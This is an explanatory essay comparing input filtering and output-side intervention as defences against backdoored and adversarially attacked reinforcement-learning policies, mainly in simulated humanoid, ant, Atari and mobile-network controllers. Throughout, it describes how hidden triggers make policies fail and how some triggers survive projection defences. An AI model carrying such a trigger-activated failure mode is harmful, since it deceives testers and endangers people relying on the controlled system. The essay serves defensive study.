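# Output-side intervention versus input filtering in continuous action spaces

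## Policies, continuous actions and the places where a safeguard can act

Many robots and network controllers choose each action with a policy, a learned function that maps observations to actions. Some observations, which can come from a faulty camera or an attacker, make a policy choose a bad action. Engineers can put a safeguard before or after the policy. Input screening rejects, cleans or replaces an observation before the policy acts on it, which requires a way to tell bad observations from good ones. Output-side intervention instead changes the action before the machine executes it, which requires a way to find a better action.

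### The control loop

Most of the research on this choice comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the loop in which such a policy runs:

1. The system holds an internal state *z*, its running summary of what it has observed so far.
2. The policy π maps that state to an action, *a* = π(*z*).
3. The environment changes in response and returns a new observation.
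4. The system updates *z* with the new observation, and the loop starts again.

Each step also produces a reward, a number that scores how well things are going. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ determines how far into the future rewards count appreciably toward the score. In Murphy's example, a system that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95 has a horizon of about two seconds. Control engineers describe the same loop but call the agent the controller and the environment the plant, and they use costs instead of rewards. Both sets of terms appear in work on safeguards.

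A policy with memory can still be acting on an observation from many steps ago, so a clean current input does not guarantee an uncorrupted decision. But the policy affects the world only through its actions. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used programming interface for these experiments, in which a single command called "step" takes an action and returns an observation and a reward. Only this command moves the simulation forward. Any harm from an upstream fault must therefore pass through the policy's actions, which is the basic appeal of guarding the output.

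### Menus and continuous spaces

In some tasks the policy chooses from a small set of actions. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the video game Pong as its example and lists three moves: up, down and stay. A safeguard for Pong could try all three and compare the results.

A continuous action space is a set of actions described by real numbers, so the actions cannot all be listed. Examples of such numbers are the torque on a robot's elbow and the share of traffic that a network controller sends down each link. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses traffic engineering as one of the running examples.

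Dividing each number's range into a few settings would restore a finite menu of actions, but with *K* settings for each of *d* joints, the menu has *K* to the power *d* entries. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints and three settings for each (push one way, push the other way, do nothing), which has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions. A humanoid robot with 17 motorised joints and the same very coarse settings would have 3¹⁷, or about 129 million.

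A safeguard for a humanoid cannot classify every possible action individually, so it has to work with regions, distances or samples. Unlike Pong, which has no action between "up" and "stay", a continuous action space contains almost identical neighbours for every action. A safeguard may therefore be able to change a dangerous action slightly and keep most of its contribution to the task.

### A race between two humanoids

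*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) presents a simulated race called run-to-goal, which later work on backdoors has reused. Two robots start face to face, each with its goal behind the other. The first to reach its goal receives a reward of +1000 and the other receives −1000. If neither reaches its goal, both receive −1000. In the humanoid version, each robot has 17 motorised joints, so each action is a list of 17 real numbers. Each robot's observation includes its own joint angles and velocities, the contact forces on its body, and its opponent's position and joint angles.

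This race has two action spaces, which are easy to confuse, especially since the robots have identical bodies. The runner's policy chooses actions from one, and the opponent chooses from the other. The runner's input includes the effect of the opponent's torques on where the opponent's limbs are, but not the torques themselves. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) defines one set of actions for the policy under attack and another for the adversary, and the next state depends on both.

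The distinction determines which search continuous actions make difficult. A defender has to search the opponent's action space to find dangerous moves, but the runner's action space to find a better move for the runner. Both spaces are continuous here, but the searches are separate and can fail in different ways.

It also limits the attacker. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping into view, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, an opponent in the race can change the runner's input only by moving. The resulting observation is accurate because the opponent really is standing like that, so a screener that looks for corrupted data has nothing to find.

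### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker hides in a policy during training and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger is the pattern in the observations, or the sequence of another agent's actions, that activates it. Chen and colleagues use a two-mode formula for this, and so do Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*:

π(*s*) = π_fail(*s*) if the trigger is active
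π(*s*) = π_win(*s*) otherwise

Here *s* is the state. In Guo and Huang's version, both the state and the action are lists of real numbers. π_win is an ordinary competent policy, and π_fail is one that loses. The formula describes only the policy's behaviour. A single neural network produces both modes, with no visible switch between them. Anyone who tests the policy without the trigger sees only π_win.

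Guo and Huang separate triggers that an attacker places directly in the observation, such as a small patch of pixels in an Atari game, from triggers that arise through an opponent's moves. Chen and colleagues treat the patch as the special case of a trigger that lasts one step. For longer triggers, they include in the state whether the trigger is active, so the same formula also covers a sequence of moves.

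In the humanoid race in *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), the trigger was an opponent standing still, which is not especially suspicious behavior. Over 1,000 simulated games without the trigger, the backdoored policy won 47.1% of the time, against 47.4% for a policy with no backdoor. Its clean performance, meaning its performance with no trigger or attack present, was almost unchanged, so it would have passed an ordinary test. With the trigger, its win rate fell to 9.9%.

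Its outright defeats fell from 52.2% to 20.8%, while ties rose from under 1% to 69.3%, presumably because neither robot reached its goal. Bansal and colleagues' scoring penalizes a race that nobody finishes as heavily as a defeat, so the backdoor still worked. Counting only defeats would have wrongly suggested that the trigger helped.

An input can be harmful even when the policy has no backdoor. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against policies that nobody had tampered with, in a related game called You Shall Not Pass, where one humanoid tries to cross a line and the other tries to stop it. Their adversary never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. A defence that only looks for planted triggers cannot be relied on to catch this kind of attack.

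### Where each response acts

The possible responses sit at different points on the loop.

| Response | What it changes | Must it recognise an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the input | The observation, before the policy receives it | Not if it cleans every observation |
| Replan | The action, after a search for a better one | Yes, if a detector starts the search |
| Substitute the action | The action, replaced by a correction or a fallback | Not in the case of a safety filter |
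| Stop | All further action | Usually, since something has to raise the alarm |

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a defence for controllers in mobile-phone networks, is an example of cleaning. It estimates the range of variation in normal observations, projects each new observation onto that range, and passes the result to the unchanged policy. It does this at every step, whether or not there is an attack. If the distance between the original observation and the cleaned one exceeds a threshold, the system also raises an alert.

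Gleave and colleagues tried a much cruder form of cleaning. They froze the part of the observation that reports the opponent's position at a typical starting value. The policy then won 99% of its games against the contorted adversary, but its losses against a normal opponent rose from 47% to 78%, because it needed the same information that the attack had used.

Replanning means searching for a better action from the current state, usually by simulating several candidates. Plan2Cleanse replans when the opponent's move is close to a known trigger. The method counts as output-side because it changes only the runner's action, not the observation or the opponent's move. But it still relies on a detector that reads the input. If the detector misses a trigger, the search never starts and the bad action goes through. A false alarm causes the system to replace an action that didn't need replacing.

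Moving the intervention to the output therefore reduces the problem of recognising attacks in continuous inputs but does not eliminate it. A defender needs only a yes-or-no judgement to decide whether to replan, but has to know roughly what an observation should have been in order to repair it.

Output substitution replaces the policy's action with a computed correction or with an action from a fallback controller, a simpler controller that engineers trust to keep the system safe. A safety filter checks every proposed action and changes any that could lead to a violation. It doesn't need to detect an attack, because it treats a dangerous torque the same way whether it came from a backdoor, a worn sensor or an ordinary gap in training.

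An output-side filter still needs a reliable estimate of the current state. In the race this is a minor concern, because the opponent's posture is real and a filter that reads it has accurate information. But if an attacker has doctored a camera image and the filter estimates the state from that same image, it checks the action against a situation that does not exist. An output-side safeguard can therefore depend on the input even if it never looks for triggers.

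Stopping is a form of output substitution with a very simple fallback, and whether it works depends on what the machine does when it receives no commands. It may be the cautious choice for an arm bolted to a bench, but a humanoid with no torque in its joints will most likely fall over, and a controller that stops allocating radio capacity may leave phones without service. In the humanoid race, Wang and colleagues found that an agent that took no action failed after about 110 steps on average, compared with 54 for an agent trained to fail quickly. The extra time is useful if a better controller can take over before the robot fails, but otherwise the robot still loses.

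### Two meanings of "safe"

Researchers use "safe" in two senses. In the first, a safeguard has worked if the system's actions, or at least its win rate or return, match those of the untriggered policy, π_win. In the second, the system is safe if it never violates a stated constraint, such as "do not fall" or "keep this force below a limit", whatever the untriggered policy would have done.

Restoring a policy's performance and keeping it within safety constraints are separate goals, and a defence can achieve either without the other. A robot that stands upright and refuses to move breaks no rule against falling, but it cannot win a race. A perfectly restored policy may still break constraints because it did so before the attack. *PNAct* (2025) reports reward separately from cost, the tally that safe reinforcement learning uses for constraint violations. In a task where a simulated car drives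 to a goal, a policy trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, had an average reward of 31.9 and a cost of 65.8 with no trigger present. A variant of PPO that penalises cost reduced the cost to 32.2, but the reward fell to 15.3. The spread around the cost figures is wide (±46.7 for PPO), so the exact ratio between them is unreliable. Still, a defence that returned the PPO policy exactly to its untriggered behaviour would also return it to a cost of around 66.

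Both senses can appear in one study. To test whether they have found a real trigger, Chen and colleagues check whether the robot falls in the humanoid race, and whether the return drops far below its usual range in the version with four-legged "ant" robots. Someone could write down falling as a constraint, but a drop in return is a departure from normal performance and may involve nothing an onlooker would call dangerous.

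Each standard also requires something a defender may not have. A constraint protects only against failures that someone thought to specify. Matching the untriggered policy does not require listing failures in advance, but the defender must know what that policy would have done, and once the trigger is active, the defender can query only the policy producing π_fail.

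## The case for screening or cleaning the inputs

If a safeguard removes the trigger from the observation during an attack, the network goes back to producing the actions of the competent policy, π_win, so the defender doesn't have to work out a better action separately.

The strongest argument for working on the input side is that the harmful signal never reaches the policy, so the policy keeps all its skill, including skill that nobody could write down as rules. A fallback controller for a humanoid would need its own way of balancing 17 joints, and replanning needs a simulator or something similar to test candidate actions. The simplest forms of cleaning need neither, and they work without retraining the policy or looking inside it. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, expect this to matter more over time, because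 training is expensive and many users will have to download policies from people they have no particular reason to trust.

Cleaning also acts before the agent chooses an action, which matters because some attacks need only one bad decision. Bharti and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent starts at a fork. Going left gives no reward at first and then 1 at every later step, while going right gives 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.95, the return is 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19 for left and 1 for right. A single triggered observation at the fork sends the agent right, and the attacker needs to do nothing more. An output-side safeguard that checked only the immediate reward would approve the move. One that looked far enough ahead would catch it, but cleaning the observation prevents the mistake without looking ahead.

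All of this depends on recovering a good enough observation without knowing what the trigger looks like.

### Projecting observations onto their normal directions

Bharti and colleagues' method, subspace projection, relies on a regularity in normal observations. An observation made of *D* numbers is a point in a *D*-dimensional space, but normal observations rarely fill that space, because some readings rise and fall together and others never change. The method finds the directions in which normal observations vary and deletes everything else:

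1. Run the policy in an environment that the defender trusts to be free of triggers. Collect *n* states and subtract their average, so that each number is a deviation from normal.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, Σ = (1/*n*)(*s*₁*s*₁ᵀ + … + *s*ₙ*s*ₙᵀ), which records how much each reading varies and which readings vary together.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors, *u*₁ to *u*_D. These are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue λ that measures the variation along it. Keep the *d* directions with the most variation, which together form the safe subspace.
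4. During operation, project each new state onto the safe subspace: Proj(*s*) = (*u*₁·*s*)*u*₁ + … + (*u*_d·*s*)*u*_d.
5. Give the projected state to the unchanged policy and execute *a* = π(Proj(*s*)).

The defender does the first three steps once, and the last two at every time step.

The method assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. Suppose the attacker adds a trigger *f* to the true state, so that the policy would normally receive *s* + *f*. If *f* is perpendicular to every direction that the defender kept, then

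Proj(*s* + *f*) = Proj(*s*) + Proj(*f*) = Proj(*s*).

The policy receives exactly the same input whether or not the attacker is there, even if the attacker chooses when and what to inject based on everything that has happened so far. The defender doesn't need a detector, and only the trigger's direction matters, not its size.

### An example with two thermometers

Suppose a policy controls a motor and reads two thermometers attached to it, with each reading given in degrees above or below that thermometer's average. Four clean states are (6, 4), (4, 6), (−6, −4) and (−4, −6). Their covariance matrix has 26 in both diagonal entries and 24 in the other two.

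One eigenvector points along (1, 1), where both thermometer readings rise or fall together, and has eigenvalue 50. The other points along (1, −1), where one rises as the other falls, and has eigenvalue 2. The first direction therefore accounts for about 96% of the variation. If the defender keeps only that direction, projection replaces both readings with their average, so (6, 4) becomes (5, 5).

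Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor that runs the motor at full power when the first thermometer reads at least 10 degrees more than the second. Clean readings never differ by more than 2, so ordinary testing would miss it. The attacker adds the trigger (8, −8) to the state (6, 4), which gives (14, −4), and the readings now differ by 18. Projection turns this into (5, 5), the same result as without the trigger, so the backdoor stays inactive.

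A different trigger can partly survive projection. Adding (8, 0) gives (14, 4), which would set off the backdoor without projection. Projection changes this to (9, 9). The readings now agree, so the backdoor doesn't fire, but the policy receives a motor temperature 4 degrees too high and may slow the motor unnecessarily. A trigger of (8, 8) would pass through projection unchanged, which would be a problem if the attacker had built the backdoor to respond to high temperatures instead of disagreement between the readings.

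Projection can also discard useful information when nobody is attacking. It removes the real 2-degree difference between the thermometers, so if that difference was an early sign of a failing bearing, the policy can no longer respond to it.

### What the guarantee says

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the protected policy can lose, even under attack:

V* − V_protected ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

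V* is the best expected return with no attacker, and V_protected is the policy's return when it acts on projected states while the attacker injects triggers. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. L limits how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change as the state changes.

The square-root term is the approximation error. It comes from the ordinary variation that projection removes, like the 2-degree difference above, and more data doesn't reduce it. The other term, ε, is the estimation error from finding the directions with a limited sample. The number of clean samples needed grows in proportion to D/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), so halving ε takes four times as many samples, and raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 takes 625 times as many. The defender also needs more samples when λ_d and λ_{d+1} are close together, because it is then hard to tell where the safe subspace ends. The bound holds with high probability,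 which the defender can raise by collecting more data.

The bound is loose in practice. In the thermometer example with γ = 0.95, the approximation error is about 566 × L, while the highest possible return is only 20, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee unless L is below about 0.035. The bound is informative mainly when the discarded directions contain almost no normal variation. Bharti and colleagues' experiments were close to this case because they kept every direction with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰.

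The theorem also assumes that the policy performs optimally when there is no trigger and that it chooses from a finite set of actions. Because projection changes only the input, an engineer could put the same projection in front of a policy that outputs joint torques, but the published proof does not cover continuous actions.

Bharti and colleagues planted backdoors in players of two Atari games, then tested the method on them. In Boxing, each state was 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger set one normally unused byte to 255. The backdoored player then moved close to its opponent and took punches without fighting back. In Breakout, each state was a stack of four images, or 28,224 numbers, and a small square in one corner made the paddle stop moving.

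With enough clean samples, projection restored the untriggered score in both games. The tests that varied the sample size used up to 24 samples in Boxing and up to 36,864 in Breakout. The safe subspace had 24 dimensions in Boxing and about 20,000 in Breakout. The score fell if the subspace had too few dimensions, which removed information the player needed, or too many, which let the trigger back in.

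### Projection in mobile networks

*ORAN-DEFEND* applies projection to Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from interchangeable software parts. Projection suits this setting well because operators may be unable to inspect or retrain the control programs they install from outside vendors. The programs' inputs are also strongly correlated, because measurements like bit rate, error rate and signal strength tend to move together.

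Each input contains eight measurements from each of the last 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. The wrapper keeps 20 directions, so cleaning one input takes roughly 6,400 multiplications. A full projection matrix for Breakout would take about 800 million multiplications per step. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) reports that running the method on Breakout took several days, longer than training the agent.

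The experiments used four published methods for planting a backdoor. Each trigger made the controller choose a harmful action, and the controller's return fell from slightly above zero to roughly −4.7. Projection recovered 100% of the lost return for all four methods when 2,048 clean states were used to find the safe subspace, and recovery was still 100% with only eight.

Those results are less impressive than they look, because the experimenters built the triggers to fit the method. They took a realistic corruption of the measurements and kept only the part outside the safe subspace, which projection necessarily deletes. They then repeated the test with the whole corruption. The table shows how much of each trigger lay outside the safe subspace, measured by length, and how much of the lost return each defence recovered. The thermometer trigger (8, 0) would score 71% on the first measure.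 The autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress and rebuild normal windows, so its output tends to look normal.

| Backdoor method | Trigger outside the safe subspace | Recovered by projection | Recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Removing two thirds of a trigger recovered less than a quarter of the lost return, so a backdoor can still mostly work on a partly cleaned input. The autoencoder's success suggests that the problem is linear projection, not cleaning in general.

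But the task was too easy to show how well either method preserves a policy's skill. The controller had only two actions, "maintain service" and "degrade service", and the first was always right, so a program that ignored its input and always chose it would have scored perfectly. The experiment also used recorded data instead of a live network, and nearly all the measured damage came from a penalty that the experimenters assigned to the harmful action. With the penalty at zero, the return under attack was −0.16, compared with −4.91 at the highest setting.

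This matters most for the result with eight samples, which *ORAN-DEFEND* calls states in one place and episodes in another. If they were states, they could define at most seven directions once the average was subtracted, so the controller scored perfectly even though the wrapper discarded nearly all of a 160-number window. Eight samples would probably not be enough in a task that needed the discarded information.

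### Predicting what the observation should have been

Older defences relied on a different regularity, that each observation should follow from the one before. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the current frame of an Atari game from earlier frames and the player's actions. Their system ran the policy on both the predicted frame and the real one. If the action probabilities differed greatly, it treated the real frame as suspect and acted on the predicted one.

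The attacks were tiny pixel changes designed to fool an ordinary policy, not backdoors. Across five games, the agents kept performing well even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames, and they did better than agents that took a random action whenever they detected an attack. But the attacker did not know about the defence, and the method needed a million training frames per game. In Pong, the detector worked better when the frame predictor was more accurate. Lin and colleagues expected the method to suit games and controlled indoor robotics more than the open world, where the next frame is much harder to predict.

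A replacement observation is especially useful in control. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey (Schott, Delas et al., 2024), notes that skipping suspicious observations works when a system doesn't have to act on each one. A walking robot needs new torques at every step, so it can't wait for a better reading.

In *Recover Triggered States*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) applied the prediction idea to a backdoored policy with continuous actions. They tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their defence predicts the next state from the previous state and action, compares the prediction with the state that arrives, and acts on the prediction if the two differ too much. It needed about 50,000 recorded steps from a clean environment. The better-trained of their two policies scored 2,994 with no attack, 998 when the trigger appeared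 once every 20 steps, and 3,113 with the defence on. The small gain over the clean score is probably noise.

In the same study, the more accurate of two state predictors restored less of the robot's performance. When the trigger appeared on two consecutive steps out of every 20, the undefended score fell to 64. A predictor trained only to match the true state raised it to 679. One trained to match both the state and the action the policy would take there raised it to 3,085, even though its predicted states were further from the truth on average (an error of 0.63 against 0.41). In a continuous action space, a small error in the state can produce a quite different torque, so a cleaned observation should be judged by the action it leads to. This is the most relevant evidence for backdoored robots, but it comes from one simulated robot and an attacker who tampered with at most a tenth of the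 steps.

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, tested a broader set of five simulated robots, from Hopper up to a humanoid with 376 input numbers and 17 joints. They trained two policies for each robot. Their attacker added small amounts of noise to the observations. One network, the detector, learned what normal sequences of observations look like and flagged departures from them. When it did, a second network, the denoiser, estimated the true observation.

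They trained the denoiser on attacks run against stored observations, so training did not require any robot to fall. Under one of the strongest attacks, one humanoid policy scored 585 without the defence and 5,130 with it. With no attack, the ten defended policies kept between 91% and 100% of their original reward. Their reward stayed high because the denoiser changed observations only when the detector raised a flag, whereas projection changes every observation.

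Recovery under attack varied much more. An attack reduced one two-legged walker policy's reward to −38, and the defense raised it only to 1,393, compared with 3,980 for the same defended policy without an attack. Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about both the detector and the policy and tried to fool them together. The worst of these attacks reduced a four-legged robot's reward by a further 28%. Several did less damage than the original attacks, perhaps because fooling both networks at once is harder.

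They compared their defence with a form of adversarial training, which retrains the policy under attack. Schott and colleagues call adversarial training the most widely used defence against adversarial attacks. Detect-and-denoise did well for a method that leaves the original policy unchanged. It had the higher average reward under attack for six of the ten policies and the higher worst-case reward for five.

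These defences lack some of projection's advantages. A network that predicts the next state from the current state and action is a learned simulator, and a defender who has one could also use it for replanning. The denoiser doesn't need a simulator, but Xiong and colleagues trained it on examples of attacks. It generalised from two kinds of attack to two others, though all four added small amounts of noise. A defender facing a backdoor usually has no example of the trigger to train on.

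### When cleaning works best

Cleaning works best when the trigger is stateless, meaning that the whole trigger is in the input being cleaned and has no effect once removed. Under the projection theorem, the attacker can use the past to decide when to attack, but the policy depends only on the current state and has no memory that could retain a missed trigger. A trigger can also be a series of movements that are each normal. *ORAN-DEFEND* partly addresses this by cleaning 20 time steps together, but a longer pattern would not fit in its window.

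The defender also needs a clean reference sample. Bharti and colleagues suggest that the owner of a self-driving car could test-drive it for a few days in an enclosed facility. Guo and Huang also assume a clean test environment for *PolicyGuard*, so this requirement isn't unique to cleaning. When *ORAN-DEFEND* estimated the safe subspace from data in which 10% of the windows contained the full, unfiltered corruption, recovery from the BadRL backdoor dropped from 99.9% to zero, because the subspace then included the trigger's own direction. A clean sample that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. If the test drive never included snow, projection may remove the information that the policy needs the first time it snows.

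Projection works best when normal observations have a low effective dimension, meaning that a few directions account for almost all their variation. The defender then needs fewer samples, cleaning is faster, and an attacker has fewer normal-looking directions in which to hide a trigger. The mobile-network wrapper keeps 20 of 160 directions. Breakout needs about 20,000, which gives an attacker many more of them to use. Vyas and colleagues got a trigger through the projection there by using an ordinary feature of the game, a missing tile in the wall.

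## Why inputs are hard to screen when they are continuous and spread over time

Chen and colleagues recommend replanning even for "continuous action settings where fine-grained input filtering is infeasible". They give no argument, experiment or citation for calling it infeasible. Earlier in the paper, they make the weaker claim that looking for anomalies or fixed patterns in observations is "often insufficient", because triggers made of another agent's moves are rare, last several steps and depend on how the two agents interact.

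Their experiments don't test the stronger claim. In the races between simulated robots, they compared Plan2Cleanse with other ways of finding and removing backdoors, but not with an input filter. They did compare it with an input filter, Bharti and colleagues' projection, in two Atari games, where the player chooses from a small set of moves. With the trigger present, the projection did at least as well as Plan2Cleanse, scoring 0.973 against 0.950 in Pong and 21.46 against 20.50 in Breakout.

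Inputs that are continuous and spread over time are not always hard to screen. Xiong and colleagues' detector and denoiser protected a humanoid policy with continuous inputs and actions, though only against small amounts of added noise. A trigger made of another robot's movements is harder to screen for several reasons, some much better supported than others.

### The number of possible triggers

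Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) developed *PolicyCleanse*, an earlier method for finding backdoors in the same robot games. They argue that the defender has an enormous space to search, because a trigger is a sequence of continuous actions of unknown length. For the run-to-goal race, they list 8 action dimensions and 122 observation dimensions for each ant, and 17 and 380 for each humanoid.

We can roughly estimate the size of the space by dividing the range of each action number into 20 equal parts and treating all actions in the same cell as identical.

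| Robot | Cells for one step | Cells for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (8 numbers) | 20⁸ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 20⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Humanoid (17 numbers) | 20¹⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²² | 20¹⁷⁰ ≈ 10²²¹ |

A computer that checked a billion cells per second would finish the ant's single step in 26 seconds. The humanoid's single step would take about 400,000 years, and the computer could not feasibly check the ten-step sequences for either robot. So for the ant, the length of the trigger is a bigger problem than the continuous actions. A coarser grid doesn't help much, because dividing each number into only three parts still leaves about 10³⁸ cells for the ant's ten-step sequences.

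This arithmetic rules out any defence that has to label every cell, but few filters work that way. In the thermometer example, a rule that rejects any two readings more than 2 degrees apart covers infinitely many pairs with one subtraction. If each pixel has 256 brightness levels, the number of possible Breakout inputs has about 68,000 digits, and projection removes the white-square trigger without listing any of them.

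The count also treats each cell as a separate possible trigger, but a learned backdoor responds to a whole region of inputs. If a policy's output can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in its input, then an input at distance *r* from the trigger produces an action within *L* × *r* of the triggered action, so inputs close to the trigger also work. Guo and colleagues found sequences that looked different from the planted trigger but still made the robot fail.

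Chen and colleagues measured how different such sequences can be. In the humanoid race, the triggers their search found were 2.51 units from the planted one on average, while normal play was 3.70 units away. For ants, the distances were 1.88 and 2.38. A sequence could therefore activate the backdoor even when it was almost four fifths as far from the planted trigger as normal play was.

Random search gives a rough idea of how much space these regions fill. Chen and colleagues had an opponent move at random for up to 1,000 episodes from each of 500 random starting points. This search found a working trigger from 58.6% of the starting points for ants and 3.0% for humanoids. If every episode were equally likely to succeed, the chance per episode would be about 1 in 1,100 for ants and 1 in 33,000 for humanoids. If only one particular cell out of 10¹⁰⁴ worked as a trigger, random search would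 have had almost no chance of finding it. The hits are unlikely to be chance failures, because Plan2Cleanse's full search found no triggers in policies without backdoors.

When triggers fill a large region, they are easier to find, but a filter for them can be harder to design. In Guo and colleagues' two-dimensional map of ant movements, the planted trigger was on the boundary between normal moves and the triggers their search had found. A filter that blocked the whole region would probably block some normal moves too.

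The argument from regions applies only to backdoors that a network has learned. Guo and Huang also tested backdoors written as an explicit if-statement that switches to a separate failing policy when the trigger appears. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered step gets a higher suspicion score than a random normal step, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. PolicyCleanse averaged 0.718 on learned backdoors and 0.503 on if-statements. An if-statement could require an exact match, which would make the trigger as hard to find as the cell count suggests. On a physical robot, though, the rule would need some tolerance, because slipping feet and noisy sensors would keep the attacker from reproducing the trigger exactly.

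Inputs may also vary in far fewer dimensions than they nominally have. A walking robot's joints move together, and its position at one step limits where it can be at the next. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, 20 directions were enough to represent windows of 160 numbers. If normal ten-step ant sequences varied in only five directions, a grid over them would have 20⁵ cells, or 3.2 million. Five is an invented figure, but a defender could measure the real one by recording normal races and calculating their covariance matrix, as projection does. An attacker could still move in other directions, but a filter could flag those moves because normal play doesn't contain them.

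### Ordinary moves in an unusual order

The size of the input space would matter less if each step of a trigger looked strange, but a very rare sequence can consist entirely of common moves. Suppose a filter flags any move that makes up less than 1% of normal play, and an attacker builds a ten-step trigger from moves that each make up 10%. Every step would pass the filter. If the steps were independent, the whole sequence would appear by chance only once in 10¹⁰ ten-step stretches. Real movements aren't independent, so the true figure would be different, but the sequence could still be very rare.

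A filter that reads one observation at a time gives the same answer whenever it receives the same observation. If an observation occurs both in normal play and during a trigger, the filter has to block it in both cases or pass it in both. This limit is provable, and more data or computing power can't remove it.

The proof doesn't cover filters with memory. Like a filter without memory, a policy that reads only the current observation can respond to the order of past moves only if they leave some trace in that observation. Wang and colleagues therefore planted their backdoors in an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information from one step to the next. The LSTM identifies the trigger from its observations, so a filter that kept the same history could in principle identify it too. But the defender would have to learn what to look for, usually without any examples of the trigger,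 whereas the attacker trained the policy on many.

A detector can have some success without triggered examples to learn from. Guo and Huang's PolicyGuard learns what normal histories look like and flags departures from them. Its average AUROC was 0.859 across four games between simulated robots, and it still worked with triggers of 5 to 20 steps. However, it reads the policy's actions as well as its observations, and the triggered examples in the test came from the first four steps after the backdoor switched on. Some of its success may therefore come from recognising the policy's bad behaviour, not the trigger. Detecting bad behaviour is still useful for stopping an action, but the result is weaker evidence that a filter could have cleaned the input in time.

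The designer of a filter with memory also has to decide how far back it should check. Wang and colleagues varied the length of the trigger in the run-to-goal race and measured how often the backdoored robot won. Without a trigger, the ant won 49.9% of its games and the humanoid 47.1%.

| Trigger length in steps | Ant's win rate | Humanoid's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.9% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 31.7% | 14.9% |
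| 30 | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 0.0% |

A five-step trigger was enough to leave the humanoid with little chance of success. The ant was harder to disrupt, so an attacker would need a longer trigger, which would give a filter more evidence. A 20-step window like the one in *ORAN-DEFEND* would contain a whole trigger only in the first two rows of the table.

A policy's memory also makes late cleaning less useful. Wang and colleagues designed their backdoors to keep working after the trigger ended, and they estimated that an LSTM can remember for at most hundreds of steps. If a filter detects the trigger only after its last step, replacing the latest observation doesn't remove the earlier observations from the policy's memory. The defender would have to reset that memory or rerun the policy on a cleaned history.

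Waiting for visible damage takes even longer. Guo and colleagues found it hard to recognise a failing policy from its reward at the first step, and safer to wait about 40 steps. In the humanoid race, an agent trained to fail quickly lasts about 54 steps, which leaves the defender roughly 14 steps to respond. The equivalent ant lasts about 223 steps, which leaves much more time.

### Movements that really happened

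A filter that recognises a trigger in time still has to remove it from the observation. If an attacker has corrupted a sensor reading, a good repair makes the observation more accurate. But when the trigger is another robot's movement, which the defender can't change, the observation is already accurate and any alteration makes it less so.

Suppose a self-driving car has a backdoor that activates when a pedestrian raises one arm. A filter could remove the trigger by deleting the pedestrian from the camera image, but the car would then have no record of a person it must avoid. Editing the image to lower only the arm would be much safer, but the filter would first have to identify the raised arm as the trigger.

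Editing an observation doesn't, by definition, change the event behind it. How much harm the edit does depends on the task. The clearest measurement comes from Gleave and colleagues, who hid the opponent's position from a robot and found that it lost far more often to a normal opponent. But they hid the position for the whole game, and a filter that intervened only when it suspected an attack would probably do less damage in normal play.

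Sometimes the task doesn't require the edited information. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studied robots whose task had nothing to do with the position of a nearby human, yet the human's movements could still mislead them. The paper points out that the policy could fail even with a perfectly accurate estimate of the state. In this case, a defender could replace the human's position with a constant, as long as the policy still worked normally.

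The effect also disappeared when the robots trained alongside humans who walked naturally. The paper suggests that this training covered more of the possible observations, but it does not establish the cause and describes such coverage as unlikely to be achievable in more complex settings. This fix also requires retraining, which may not be possible for a defender who has downloaded a finished policy.

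### Triggers that look normal

Even a trigger in a corrupted image can be hard to remove if it looks like part of the normal scene. Vyas and colleagues call such triggers in-distribution. Their features all belong in the environment, but the combination almost never occurs unless an attacker brings it about.

They tested one in Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock tiles out of a wall. Their trigger was a missing tile. Gaps in the wall are normal, but the game's mechanics made this one practically impossible. Otherwise, they planted the backdoor the same way as the white-square backdoor from earlier work, and applied Bharti and colleagues' projection to both.

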